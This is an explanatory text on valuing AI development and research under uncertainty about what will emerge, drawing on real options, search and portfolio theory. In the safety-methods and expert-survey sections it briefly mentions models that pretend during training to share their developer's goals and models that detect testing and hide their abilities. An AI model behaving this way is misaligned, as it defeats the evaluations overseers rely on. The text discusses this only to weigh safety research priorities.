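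It does require that the order of the releases carry no information, and this can be tested. A kind that has appeared only once should be as likely to have appeared early in the record as late. If most of the one-off kinds come from the last few releases, the process has probably changed. To run this test, people would have to agree on what counts as a release and what counts as a kind, and 20 releases would be a small sample.

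AI will probably fail the test, because each generation of models uses more compute than the last, developers keep changing their methods, and AI has begun to speed up the research. Schipper acknowledges that exchangeability may fail after a radical discovery that changes the world. An AI system that can do AI research would be such a discovery, because it would change the process that produces all later models.

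If the process has changed, the older draws are poor evidence about the next one. Suppose the last 5 of the 20 releases used a new training method and produced 4 kinds of ability. A forecaster who restarts the count at the change, with α = 0.5 and θ = 1, gets (2 + 1)/6, or a 50% chance of a new kind, compared with 24% from the whole record. The estimate also depends on how people sort abilities into kinds. Merging the original 8 kinds into 4 broader ones lowers the 24% to 14%.

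So the formula gives at best a rough starting point for the next generation of models. It is better suited to a process that stays much the same, such as users reporting faults in a model that the developer has stopped changing. If 200 reports have revealed 40 kinds of fault, the chance that the next report describes a new kind is about 10%, again with α = 0.5 and θ = 1. A team that handles ten reports a day can expect about one new kind of fault a day at first. Even here, the formula oddly implies that discoveries never stop, however many faults users have already found.

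### What a preference for flexibility reveals

People also reveal expectations about the unknown by paying to keep their choices open. Kreps (1979) studied this in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, where a person chooses a menu now and an item from it later. Someone who knows they will want fish gains nothing from a menu that also offers steak. Someone who prefers a menu with both dishes to a menu with either one alone must be unsure which they will want.

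Kreps showed that anyone whose choices between menus meet some mild conditions acts as if they had a set of possible future tastes. They score a menu by taking the best item on it under each taste and adding up the results:

V(menu) = sum, over the possible tastes, of the utility of the best item on the menu

Suppose fish is worth 10 and steak 4 under one taste, and the values are reversed under the other. A menu with one dish scores 14, and a menu with both scores 20. In 1992 Kreps suggested that the tastes could stand for circumstances the person cannot describe. If a developer paid more for chips that can run any type of model than for chips that can run only its current design, that would suggest it expects to want something else, even if it has no idea what.

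Menu choices reveal much less than a list of states with probabilities. A taste that is twice as likely but matters half as much adds the same amount to the score, so the score doesn't show how likely a future want is separately from how important it is. Menu choices may not even identify the set of tastes. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini give the example of a person who always prefers longer menus. Two sets of tastes with none in common explain this person's choices equally well. They solved this by adding lotteries between items to the menus, which leaves essentially one set of tastes that fits. They took no position on whether the person really foresees these tastes or only behaves as if foreseeing them.

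A person can also value flexibility and still overlook some of their future tastes. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, compare the menus people choose with what they later pick from them, and work out when the comparison shows that someone completely overlooked a future taste. A developer that pays nothing for flexibility might therefore be certain of its needs, or might never have imagined that they could change.

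### Chance without size

Schipper's formula gives the chance that something new will appear but doesn't describe it, and so doesn't give its value. The formula is the same for harmful and profitable abilities. If a new kind of ability has a 24% chance of appearing, it adds $240 million to the expected value of the next model if it would be worth $1 billion, and $12 billion if it would be worth $50 billion.

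Karni and Vierø's utility of the unknown measures how a person feels about surprises, not how large they will be. The average size of past surprises helps somewhat, but less if a few very large ones account for most of the total, since a short record may not include any of them. An investor can compare the price with what earlier models earned in total, surprises included, and usually can't lose more than the amount invested. Someone preparing for harm may have no record of comparable harms, and their possible losses have no such limit. With a 24% chance of a new danger, general preparation that removes 5% of the harm is worth up to $12 million if the harm would be $1 billion, and up to $1.2 billion if it would be $100 billion.

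## Real options: when to invest, when to wait and when to buy a test

A buyer who doesn't know what an investment will be worth can sometimes find out more before paying. Real options theory works out whether the extra knowledge is worth the delay. Take a project that costs 100, can't be undone, and will prove worth either 180 or 60 with equal chance. The news will arrive next year whether or not anyone has invested. Ignoring interest, investing now is worth

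0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 60 − 100 = 20

An investor who waits will invest only if the news is good, so waiting is worth 0.5 × (180 − 100) = 40. An investor who follows the familiar rule of investing whenever the expected value exceeds the cost would invest today and lose the chance to invest next year, which is worth 20 more than investing now.

Waiting usually has a cost too. If a project started today would earn 25 in the coming year on top of the 180 or 60, investing now would be worth 45, which is more than waiting is worth.

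Investors often have to pay to learn what a project is worth. If the only way to find out is a pilot that costs 10, running the pilot and then choosing is worth 40 − 10 = 30. This is still better than investing without the information, and the investor should be willing to pay up to 20 for such a pilot. But a pilot must be fairly accurate to be worth much. If it gives the right answer only 80% of the time, the project is worth 156 on average after an encouraging result and 84 after a discouraging one. The investor goes ahead only after an encouraging result, so running the pilot is worth 0.5 × 56 − 10 = 18, slightly less than investing at once.

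The natural pilot for an AI developer is a small training run, but small runs predict a large model's abilities poorly.

### How far value must exceed cost

In the example the news comes all at once. The value of most projects keeps changing, so an investor has to keep deciding whether to wait a little longer. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out when to stop waiting. In its simplest form, with a fixed cost, their rule is to invest once the project's value reaches

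V* = I × β / (β − 1)

Here I is the cost of the investment. V is the present value of everything the finished project is expected to earn, and V* is the level of V at which the investor should go ahead. β is a number greater than 1:

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √[ ((r − δ)/σ² − 1/2)² + 2r/σ² ]

where r is the interest rate and σ is the volatility of V, the standard deviation of its percentage change over a year. The payout rate, δ, is the return that an owner of the finished project would earn each year and a waiting investor misses, as a share of the project's value. The formula assumes that V moves continuously by random percentages (a process called geometric Brownian motion), and that the opportunity to invest never expires.

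The formula comes from comparing all rules of the form "invest when V reaches C". Such a rule brings a gain of C − I at an unknown date. On average, a dollar paid on that date is worth (V/C)^β today, so the rule is worth (C − I) × (V/C)^β. V* is the C that maximizes this value, given that a higher C means a larger gain that arrives later or perhaps never.

With interest and payout rates of 4% and volatility of 20%, β is 2 and the investor should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. At 40% volatility, β is about 1.37 and the threshold rises to about 3.7 times the cost. At 20% volatility, if a project costs 100 and is worth 150, investing now gains 50, but waiting until the project is worth 200 has a present value of 100 × (150/200)², or about 56.

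The threshold falls quickly when waiting means losing more value. Plans for an AI model probably lose value faster than plans for a factory. At 40% volatility, raising the payout rate from 4% to 30% lowers the threshold from 3.7 times the cost to about 1.3. McDonald and Siegel's 1982 working paper also considers opportunities that can suddenly become worthless, for instance because another firm launches a better product. This risk affects the decision in the same way as a higher interest rate. If such losses occur at a rate of 20% a year and the payout rate is 4%, the threshold falls from 3.7 to about 1.8.

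A fast-moving field therefore gives a developer a reason to wait, because values swing widely, and a reason to hurry, because old plans lose their worth. The formula can't show which reason is stronger without estimates of both effects. It was also meant for public decisions. The paper opens with the example of a canal through the Everglades, where a government could put off building but could never restore the ecology afterwards.

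### Why only bad news favours waiting

Bernanke (1983), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, explained falls in investment during recessions by the value of waiting for information. In his argument, the decision to wait depends on how bad the possible bad news is and not on how good the possible good news is, a result now known as the bad news principle. The rule in Bernanke's 1980 working paper is to invest when the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the investment will prove a mistake times the expected size of that mistake.

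In the two-date example, waiting avoids a 50% chance of losing 40, so it is worth 20 more than investing now. If the good outcome rises from 180 to 280, investing now is worth 70 and waiting is worth 90, so the difference is still 20. If instead the bad outcome falls from 60 to 40, the difference grows to 30.

Making both changes raises the project's expected value from 120 to 160 but also strengthens the case for waiting. An investor who would earn an extra 25 by starting early should invest in the original project at once, but should wait with the improved project, because investing now is worth 85 and waiting is worth 90.

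The size of the good outcome doesn't affect the choice between investing now and waiting, because an investor who waits for good news still gets that outcome. *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz, 2004) shows that the principle also holds when profits rise and fall over many periods. A regulation that reduces profits only above the level at which a firm would enter a market makes entry less valuable but doesn't change when the firm should enter.

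This helps a developer that can't name its next model's best uses. To decide when to invest, it mainly needs to know how likely the model is to earn less than it cost, and by how much. It needs some idea of the total gains to decide whether the project is worth pursuing at all, but it doesn't need to know which uses they will come from.

The principle depends on two assumptions that often fail in AI. The first is that the good outcome will still be available after the wait, but rivals may prevent this. The second is that new information will arrive without the investment. A developer can learn about chip prices and demand for existing models by waiting, but somebody has to train the next model to find out what it can do.

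### Runs that buy the right to another run

If investing is the only way to learn, a developer can still invest in stages. *Real Options Analysis* credits the economist Stewart Myers with coining the term "real options" in 1977. *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity* (McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, 2004) explains that economists had already divided a company's market value into the income from what it owned and the value of its opportunities to grow. Myers treated those opportunities as options to buy more productive capacity later. This early work left the opportunities undefined, so the idea of a growth option did not require a list of future products.

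A training run can buy such an option. Imagine that a first run costs 50 and the resulting model earns 40, a loss of 10. The run also gives the developer the data, software and experience to attempt a second run that costs 130, and it reveals whether the second model would be worth 180 or 60. The second run loses 10 on average, so a commitment to both at the outset is worth −20. A developer that trains the second model only after good news gets

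−10 + 0.5 × (180 − 130) = 15

So it can make sense to start a programme that would lose money on average if the developer had to finish it. In 1981 Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman analysed research and development projects of this kind, which a firm pays for in stages and can stop partway. The first run works like the pilot in the earlier example, except that it produces something to sell.

The value of a longer chain of runs depends heavily on the later runs. If the first run loses 10, the second loses 30 and the third gains 200, and each of the first two has a 50% chance of justifying the next, the chain is worth −10 + 0.5 × (−30 + 0.5 × 200) = 25. If each chance is 30%, the chain is worth −1. *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* (Kurz, Stricker and colleagues, 2026) valued an AI energy-software company milestone by milestone and found that the risk was concentrated in its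 options to continue at later stages. The study covered only one company and had no later sale price to compare with the valuation.

A scaling law removes only part of the uncertainty at each stage, since it can't predict whether customers will pay enough for one model to justify the next. A developer that has already committed to buying computing for later training runs has given up some of its freedom to stop, which makes the programme worth less.

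### What a developer can estimate

These calculations don't require knowing what the 180 consists of. A developer can estimate the cost of the next run from its size, and the range of possible total values from what earlier models earned. These estimates are rough but usable even when the payoff's form is unknown. For example, a developer that can't tell whether the volatility of its next model's value is 20% or 40% can only place the threshold between 2 and 3.7 times the cost.

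The traded twin asset that option pricing often relies on is harder to replace. A trader can value a share option without forecasting whether the share will rise, because the right mixture of shares and borrowed money, adjusted as the share price moves, reproduces the option's payoff. The option should therefore cost as much as the mixture. An oil company can do something similar for an undeveloped field, because the field's value moves with the price of oil. But no asset moves closely with the value of abilities that nobody has identified. Chipmakers' shares follow general demand for AI, but they are a poor guide to whether one developer's next model will be unusually useful. The developer can still use the threshold formula, but it has to choose a discount rate that reflects its own attitude to the risk it can't hedge. Two sensible developers may therefore reach different answers from the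 same forecasts.

A developer also lacks a clear rule for when to exercise its option. The holder of an option to buy a share at $50 by December knows to use it if the share is trading above $50 on the last day, but a developer can't list all the abilities that would justify another training run, because it hasn't thought of some of them yet.

### When to give up

The staged programme was worth 15 only because the developer stopped after bad news. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argued that a firm exploring a new technology often can't tell when to stop, because if the technology disappoints, the firm can try another design or look for other customers. They called this the "impossibility of proving failure", since no number of failures proves that the technology can't succeed. In their view, a series of investments isn't a real option just because each one leads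 to the next.

The managers who run a project make it harder to stop, because their careers depend on it and they know less than senior executives about what else the firm could do with the money. At one technology company that Adner and Levinthal spoke to, staff used the name "death row" for projects that the company had formally decided to end but kept reprieving.

In the two-run programme, a developer that carries on after bad news pays 130 for a model worth 60, a loss of 70. The programme is worth 15 if the developer always stops after bad news and −20 if it never does. It breaks even if the developer carries on in about 43% of those cases.

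Adner and Levinthal's remedy was to fix the target market, the technical goals and the deadline in advance. This makes it possible to stop a project, but the firm may then abandon it just as it produces something valuable that nobody had planned. They concluded that options reasoning suits an overseas factory or a licence better than a new technology with many possible uses. A general-purpose AI model has many possible uses, so by their reasoning it is very poorly suited to this approach.

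McGrath and colleagues replied that this definition was far too narrow. A firm can respond to news by changing a project's scale or purpose, as well as by abandoning it. Rules written at the start reflect what the firm knew then, and the point of an exploratory project is to learn more. In their view, an investment has no option value only if it creates no future choices and gives the firm no privileged access to later opportunities. They also blamed failures such as the Iridium satellite telephone network on firms applying options reasoning with too little discipline.

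Their main practical example was a company that planned to offer services over Bluetooth. The original plan required a large irreversible investment and assumed that millions of people would have suitable devices within three years. McGrath advised the team, which switched to small markets where customers would pay to solve an existing problem. The company later closed the venture as a separate business and made it part of an existing one. Having spent less made this easier. The case shows that a firm can limit its losses without knowing in advance exactly what failure will look like, but it is a single case told by an adviser who took part, and it doesn't show that firms usually manage to stop.

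Another reply, *Real options pricing and organizations* (Kogut and Kulatilaka, 2004), suggested that firms develop rules of thumb to counter their biases, because firms that handle such investments badly suffer for it. This is plausible where a firm makes many similar investments, but less reassuring for frontier AI training, where a few developers have made a small number of very large ones.

In *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), Adner and Levinthal replied that their critics had treated a strategic trade-off as only a problem of implementation. They distinguished investments that give access to follow-on projects specified in advance from experiments that discover new ones. A firm that gets better at abandoning experiments will lose some of these discoveries.

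Form uncertainty makes this trade-off hard to resolve. Suppose that training the second model after bad news might reveal an unplanned use worth 200. The developer should then pay the 130 for the run only if the chance of finding such a use is above 35%. The failures so far can't disprove a manager's belief that the chance is 50%.

Sunk costs can also make it right to continue a project that was a mistake to start. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, calls this rational escalation. If 80 of the second run's cost is for a data centre that the developer built before the news arrived and can't sell, finishing the run costs only another 50, so even a model worth 60 is worth training. But the developer no longer saves anything by waiting for the news, and the programme as a whole is worth −20, the same as if it had committed to both runs at the start. The developer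 keeps more of the option's value if it can rent out the computing or use it for something else.

Successive training runs don't exactly match either side's description. A run has a budget, a planned length and a loss that the developer can check against a forecast, so technical failure is fairly easy to recognise. Commercial failure is harder to recognise because users may discover valuable abilities after release, as they did with GPT-3's chain-of-thought reasoning.

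A developer can partly avoid this by making the next training run depend on total revenue instead of particular uses. For example, it might decide not to train a larger model unless the current one earns back half its cost within a year. Anyone can check whether that target has been met without knowing what customers will use the model for. The rule will sometimes stop a programme too early, especially if the best uses take more than a year to find, but it leaves the developer free to pursue unexpected uses in the meantime.

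### Pilot early, commit late

Companies that buy AI face a similar choice, since a system they install today may soon be out of date. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI fully now, run a pilot, or wait. The firm's gain from AI is its skill at using it multiplied by the quality of the AI available, which Tewari calls the frontier. A firm that deploys now pays the full cost and starts earning immediately, but its system captures only part of any later progress. A firm that waits sees how far the frontier has moved before deciding. A pilot earns nothing directly, but it makes the firm more skilled by the time it decides.

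In Tewari's illustration, full deployment costs 2, the pilot costs 0.12 and today's frontier is 1. The pilot raises the firm's skill from 0.8 to 1.2, while full deployment raises it to 1. The values below are the net gains from each choice.

| Expected future frontier | Share of later progress an early system captures | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
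| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

If an early system captures only 20% of later progress, the pilot is the best choice whether the expected frontier is 1.8 or 2.4. Raising the expected frontier from 1.8 to 2.4 adds 0.114 to the value of deploying now, 0.146 to the value of waiting and 0.609 to the value of the pilot. So faster progress can make AI more valuable but immediate deployment less attractive relative to waiting or running a pilot. If the system is easy to upgrade and captures 80% or 90% of later progress, deploying now is best.

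More uncertainty about the frontier, with the same average, also makes waiting and piloting more valuable, because the firm can decline to deploy if progress is disappointing. It doesn't change the value of deploying immediately. A pilot still beats waiting only if the skill it builds adds more to the later decision than the pilot costs, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify one. At an expected frontier of 1.8, the firm should pay up to about 0.22 for the pilot rather than wait, and at 2.4, up to about 0.69. A pilot that teaches staff how to check an AI system's work may be worth this much, because the skill carries over to the next model, but a polished demonstration of the current model probably isn't.

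The numbers are illustrations, not estimates from real firms. Tewari also works for a firm that invests in AI. The model assumes that firms know in advance how much they will learn from a pilot, and that a firm that deploys early can't pay to rebuild its system later. If it could, early deployers would gain from uncertainty too, and the case for waiting would be weaker.

The results don't transfer directly to developers, because in the model the frontier advances whatever the firm does, whereas a leading developer has to pay for some of that advance. If every developer waited to see how good the next AI models were, those models would not be built. The model also represents the frontier as a single number, so better programming and better translation count as the same improvement. But a company piloting AI has to guess which of its skills will still be useful if the next AI model improves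 at something unexpected. Skills such as measuring the quality of results and preparing data are a safer investment than expertise in one AI model's current strengths.

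## Choosing a portfolio of research projects with unknown results

A research manager usually has too little money to fund every possible project and no way to know which will work. Ranking projects by their separate values and funding those at the top can go wrong, because the value of one project often depends on which others the manager funds.

### Decision trees and the value of information

In decision analysis, an analyst splits a project into events that specialists can judge separately and asks them how likely each event is. The analyst arranges the answers in a decision tree, a diagram that branches at every choice and every uncertain event, then works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the best option at each choice.

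The method suits drug development. *Portfolio Management in New Drug Development* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2014) describes cycles of 4 to 16 years with a high chance of failure at every stage. Suppose a clinical trial costs $20 million and has a 30% chance of success. A successful drug costs another $50 million to launch, and its market will be worth either $200 million (a 40% chance) or $80 million. Launching is then worth 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 80 − 50 = $78 million on average, so the project is worth 0.3 × 78 − 20 = $3.4 million.

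The tree also shows how much a study of the market's size would be worth. If the company knew the size before the trial, it would cancel the trial in the small market, where it would lose $11 million on average, and go ahead in the large market, where it would gain $25 million on average. The project would then be worth 0.4 × 25 = $10 million, which is $6.6 million more than without the study, so the company should pay up to $6.6 million for it. After a successful trial, the same study would be worth nothing because the company would launch the drug in either market.

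These results are only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate them. If the trial's true chance of success is 20%, the project loses $4.4 million on average. The people who know most about a drug's chances are often those who most want the project to continue, so their estimates may be too high.

### SmithKline Beecham

The drug company SmithKline Beecham had to choose which research projects to fund without knowing their results. Project leaders competed for money by pitching their projects, according to a lecture published by HSTalks. *How SmithKline-Beecham Makes Better Resource-Allocation Decisions* (Sharpe and Keelin, 1998) describes how the company tried to take the politics out of these decisions in 1993.

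The new process had three phases. Project teams first drew up several possible plans instead of one, including what they would do with more money and with less. According to R&D Today, decision trees then gave each project an upper and a lower valuation, which a selection panel debated until everyone was content, and finally an independent group inside the company chose a portfolio. The panel could discuss the portfolio as a whole without going back to arguing about individual valuations.

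*Making R&D Portfolio Management More Effective* (2013) reports that the portfolio's expected value rose by $2.6 billion from an effort that cost several million dollars. R&D Today mentions a projected tripling of the return on assets. Both figures are forecasts, not measurements of later sales, and the 2013 article acknowledges that it is very difficult to prove portfolio management improves a company's actual profits.

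Forecasts of this kind tend to be too high. Suppose ten projects are each worth $100 million, and the estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $20 million. On average, the highest estimate will be about $131 million. A company that chooses projects by their estimates and then uses the same estimates to measure its gain will count some of its errors as gains. The open review may still have improved the choices, since it made exaggerated claims harder to defend.

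### Several attempts at the same goal

Sometimes a manager needs only one project to succeed. The economist Richard Nelson studied this case at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he favoured developing several designs at once when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

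Suppose a success is worth 100, a second success adds nothing, and each attempt costs 5 and has an independent 20% chance of succeeding. The nth attempt matters only if all the earlier ones fail, so it adds

100 × 0.2 × 0.8^(n−1)

Suppose a manager can fund several independent attempts at the same problem. Each costs 5 and has a 20% chance of success, and the manager gains 100 if at least one succeeds. The first attempt adds 20 to the expected payoff, the seventh adds 5.2 and the eighth adds 4.2, so the manager should fund seven. Together they have a 79% chance of at least one success and an expected net value of 79 − 35 = 44, compared with 15 for a single attempt. Funding all seven is the right decision even though, on average, more than five of them will fail.

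*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells an example from Nelson's 1961 article about how many prototypes of a fighter plane to build. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of being a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise, finishing the plane takes another $100 million and 50 months. On average, the plane costs $90 million and takes 58 months with one prototype, but $88 million and 51 months with two built in parallel, because the better chance of a good design saves more than the second prototype costs. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best.

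Scherer objected that Nelson had left out the option of building prototypes one at a time and stopping at the first good one. Building up to three prototypes, one after another, lowers the average cost to $80.4 million but takes almost 66 months. In the simpler example, if delay costs nothing, repeating single attempts until one succeeds is worth 75, compared with 44 for seven attempts at once. Two rounds, with four attempts first and seven more only if those fail, are worth 57, and a third round raises this to 63. Scherer's calculations also showed that adding the second round makes the biggest difference.

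Scherer's conclusion that a lower chance of success calls for more parallel attempts is true only up to a point. In the example, the best number of attempts rises from four at a 50% chance of success to seven at 20%, then falls to three at 6%. Below 5%, no attempt is worth its cost.

The US atomic bomb programme is a famous case of parallel research. It began with five ways of producing the nuclear material and carried four into production. Experts changed their ranking of the methods several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 they rated the centrifuge among the best, but less than a year later the programme cancelled its centrifuge plant.

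### When attempts fail together

Seven attempts are the right number only if they fail independently. Suppose instead that they all rest on the same idea, which has a 50% chance of being wrong, in which case they all fail. Otherwise, each has an independent 40% chance of success. Each attempt still has a 20% chance overall, but the nth now adds 20 × 0.6^(n−1). The fourth adds 4.3, which is less than it costs, so the manager should stop at three. Three attempts are worth 24 after costs, compared with 14 for seven.

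A fourth project may still be worth funding if it rests on a different idea. There is a 61% chance that the first three projects all fail, so an independent project with just a 10% chance of success raises the chance of at least one success by 6.1 percentage points. The manager should choose it over another project of the original kind, even though the latter is twice as likely to succeed. Scherer points out that attempts are more likely to be correlated when a single organisation runs all of them, because it may favour certain broad approaches.

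### Which project to try first

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, treated research projects as closed boxes. The searcher pays to open a box, learns what reward it holds, and in the end keeps only the best reward found. A box's reservation value, z, is the sure reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box. If delay costs nothing, z is the number for which

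cost of opening = average of (reward − z), counting results below z as zero

The searcher should always open the closed box with the highest reservation value, and stop once the best reward found is higher than the reservation value of every box still closed.

Suppose box A costs 5 to open and has a 20% chance of holding 100. Its reservation value z solves 5 = 0.2 × (100 − z), so z is 75. Box B also costs 5 and is certain to hold 55, so its reservation value is 50. The searcher should open A first, although A alone is worth 15 and B alone is worth 50. Starting with A is worth −5 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (55 − 5) = 55. A searcher who starts with B nets 50 and should still open A, which adds 0.2 × (100 − 55) − 5 = 4 and brings the total to 54. Starting with A is better because the searcher doesn't have to pay for B in the 20% of cases where A holds 100.

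The order in which two projects are tried often matters much less than the decision to try both. In Weitzman's example of two production technologies, the better order is worth 56.3 and the worse one 55.9.

The order in which the searcher opens the boxes doesn't depend on how bad their poor results are, because the searcher can ignore a poor result and take something else. By contrast, Bernanke's rule for when to invest depends only on the bad outcomes.

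Weitzman's rule assumes that the boxes are independent and that the searcher can open all of them. A manager who can afford only one project should choose B. If the rewards are correlated, Weitzman thought it would probably help to start with a box that reveals something about the others, but found no simple rule for this case. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, shows that the best order can also change if the searcher may take a box without opening it, as a company does when it adopts a method it hasn't tested.

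### When nobody can list the results

Weitzman's searcher knows every possible reward in a box and its probability, but not which reward the box contains. Sommer and Loch (2004), in *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty*, study projects whose managers don't even know which factors will decide the result. They compare trial-and-error learning, in which a team changes its plans and goals as new facts emerge, with selectionism, in which a company pursues several approaches independently and picks one afterwards.

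Selectionism works only if the company waits to pick a winner until the unforeseen factors that matter have appeared. Suppose one such factor has a 50% chance of ruining each design, independently of the others. A company that keeps three designs going until the factor appears has an 87.5% chance that at least one survives. If it picks a winner earlier, using tests that don't involve the factor, its chance is 50% however many designs it started with. An AI developer that compares training methods on today's tests would be picking too early if the methods differ mainly in an ability that nobody is testing.

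Trial and error depends on how easily the team can make repairs. A team that pays for only one design and can repair the damage 80% of the time will succeed in 90% of cases. Repairs are harder in a complex system, where changing one part can upset others, so rival projects become relatively more attractive.

*Complexity uncertainty reduction strategies and project performance revised* builds on this work with the premise that a strategy improves a project's performance only if it suits the project's kind of complexity. Sommer and Loch also worked with Jing Dong to test their ideas on start-ups in Shanghai, and found that companies were more successful when their strategy suited their circumstances. But the companies chose their own strategies, so good managers may have been better at both choosing a strategy and running a company.

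### Why average returns mislead

A few projects usually produce most of the returns from research. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) found that the most profitable 10% of innovations earned between 48% and 93% of the total return, depending on the sample.

In the 2011 paper, Scherer simulated such returns by setting each payoff to $1,000 × 10^N, where N is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The median payoff is $1,000, but the mean is about $14,200, and seven in eight projects earn less than the mean. Scherer generated 40 sets of 100 payoffs. The largest payoff was $58,010 in one set and $1,065,124 in another. All 4,000 payoffs averaged $7,032, about half the true mean, because much of the mean comes from payoffs so rare that even 4,000 draws can include too few of them.

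When returns are this uneven, pooling projects reduces risk very slowly. In the earlier example of a hundred independent applications, the standard deviation of the total was 30% of its mean. For a hundred independent projects with Scherer's payoffs, it would be about 140%, and reducing it to 30% would take about 2,200 projects. An AI developer whose revenue depends on a few very successful uses can therefore predict its total revenue much less accurately than the earlier example suggested.

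A manager who judges a research programme by its failure rate, or by the average return on its first few projects, will probably undervalue it. Scherer and Harhoff recommended paying attention to the few big successes instead. But focusing on them makes it harder to know when to stop a bad programme, a difficulty Adner and Levinthal raised.

### Safety methods that share a weakness

Developers combine several methods for making AI models safe, so that one may hold if another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that this works only to the extent that the methods fail independently. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and 10% of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated.

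Dung and Mai compared seven methods with seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in a model's abilities or a model that pretends during training to share its developer's goals. Three methods that fit easily into current training shared five weaknesses. These methods train a model on human ratings of its answers, on another AI model's ratings, or under a weaker model's supervision.

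Two other methods complemented each other much better. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers alter the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty. The only weakness they clearly shared was that good behaviour learned in training might not carry over to new situations. Six of the seven methods had it. The comparison rests on Dung and Mai's reasoning, not on experiments, and it doesn't estimate how likely any of the conditions are.

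One argument is that funders should often prefer a method with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one with common weaknesses. Suppose a developer's current methods share a weakness that makes them all fail 5% of the time. Adding another method with the same weakness can't bring the failure rate below 5%, but adding one that fails 30% of the time for unrelated reasons would bring it down to 1.5%.

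A new method helps only if developers use it. Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but pursue no goals of its own, avoids most of the weaknesses that Dung and Mai considered. But they expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would give companies a strong incentive not to adopt it. They suggest that publicly funded projects may be better placed to develop it.

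### What experts would fund

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research, each rating only areas they knew. They scored each area from 1 to 5 on its importance in preventing severe harm and on its tractability, meaning whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The survey then multiplied the two averages. Research on forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow came first, with 5 × 4.25 = 21.25. This research studies uncertainty about form itself, but only three people rated its importance and four its tractability. Research on detecting hidden abilities scored 18.59 and had 16 raters, so its score is more reliable.

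Such scores are a poor substitute for expected values. If returns to safety research are as uneven as returns to other research, the best area may be worth a hundred times as much as a typical one, but its score on this scale can't exceed 25. The ranking also depends on the budget. Access control, which limits who can reach a model and its internal workings, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and might rank higher for a funder with far more than $10 million.

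Eight of the ten highest-ranked areas were about anticipating dangerous abilities. A funder who paid for the top ten would have many projects that could fail together, for instance if models can tell when researchers are testing them and hide what they can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes such behavior as a growing problem. It also made society's resilience to AI failures and misuse a fourth main area of research, because recent incidents had shown that prevention alone wasn't enough. Funding resilience is a good way to diversify, since a hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack doesn't depend on anyone having tested the attacker's model correctly.

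*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks priorities separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness. The more than 20 experts consulted put a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI systems first for importance, and an open collection of security tools and guidance first for cost-effectiveness. Only some of the top priorities appear on both lists. Three authors work for Irregular, which sells some of the services the paper recommends. The paper discloses this, and independent reviewers checked its recommendations.

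Surveys that cover more than technical research can produce different results. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* polled 59 people in February 2026, before a summit on existential risk. Asked to name up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14. Advocacy and policy work ranked near the top. The question was about additional resources, so the result doesn't show that respondents placed little value on existing technical research. One critic estimated that the invitees represented only about 30% of thinking in the field.

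*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed a much larger group of 272 experts, but about how severe the risks were, not how well any countermeasure would work. A funder would need to know how well each countermeasure would work, and how likely it is to work if another has failed. Future surveys could ask experts to estimate, for example, the chance that debate would work on a model after representation engineering had failed on it.

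## General-purpose technologies: large returns through uses found later

The steam engine began as a pump for flooded mines. Engineers improved it until it could drive textile mills, railways and ships, and it later generated electricity, which had even more uses. Someone who paid to improve the early engines could profit from railways without having foreseen them, as long as railway companies bought engines. AI developers hope to make money in much the same way.

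### Why the core developer needn't know the uses

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the standard model of this process in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995). One sector makes a core technology, such as computer chips, and many other industries build their own inventions around it. Better chips raise the return to designing products that contain them, and more such products raise the return to improving the chips.

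In the model, both sides tend to invest too little. Suppose a developer can improve its AI system, and ten industries could each use the improved system to build an application worth 15. Fees give the developer half of that value. Each industry will spend at most 7.5 on its application, although any cost below 15 would be worth paying. If each application costs 6 to build, the improvement is worth 150 − 60 = 90 in total, but the developer will spend at most the 75 it collects in fees. Changing the fee doesn't solve the problem, because a lower fee encourages the industries to invest but gives the developer less reason to.

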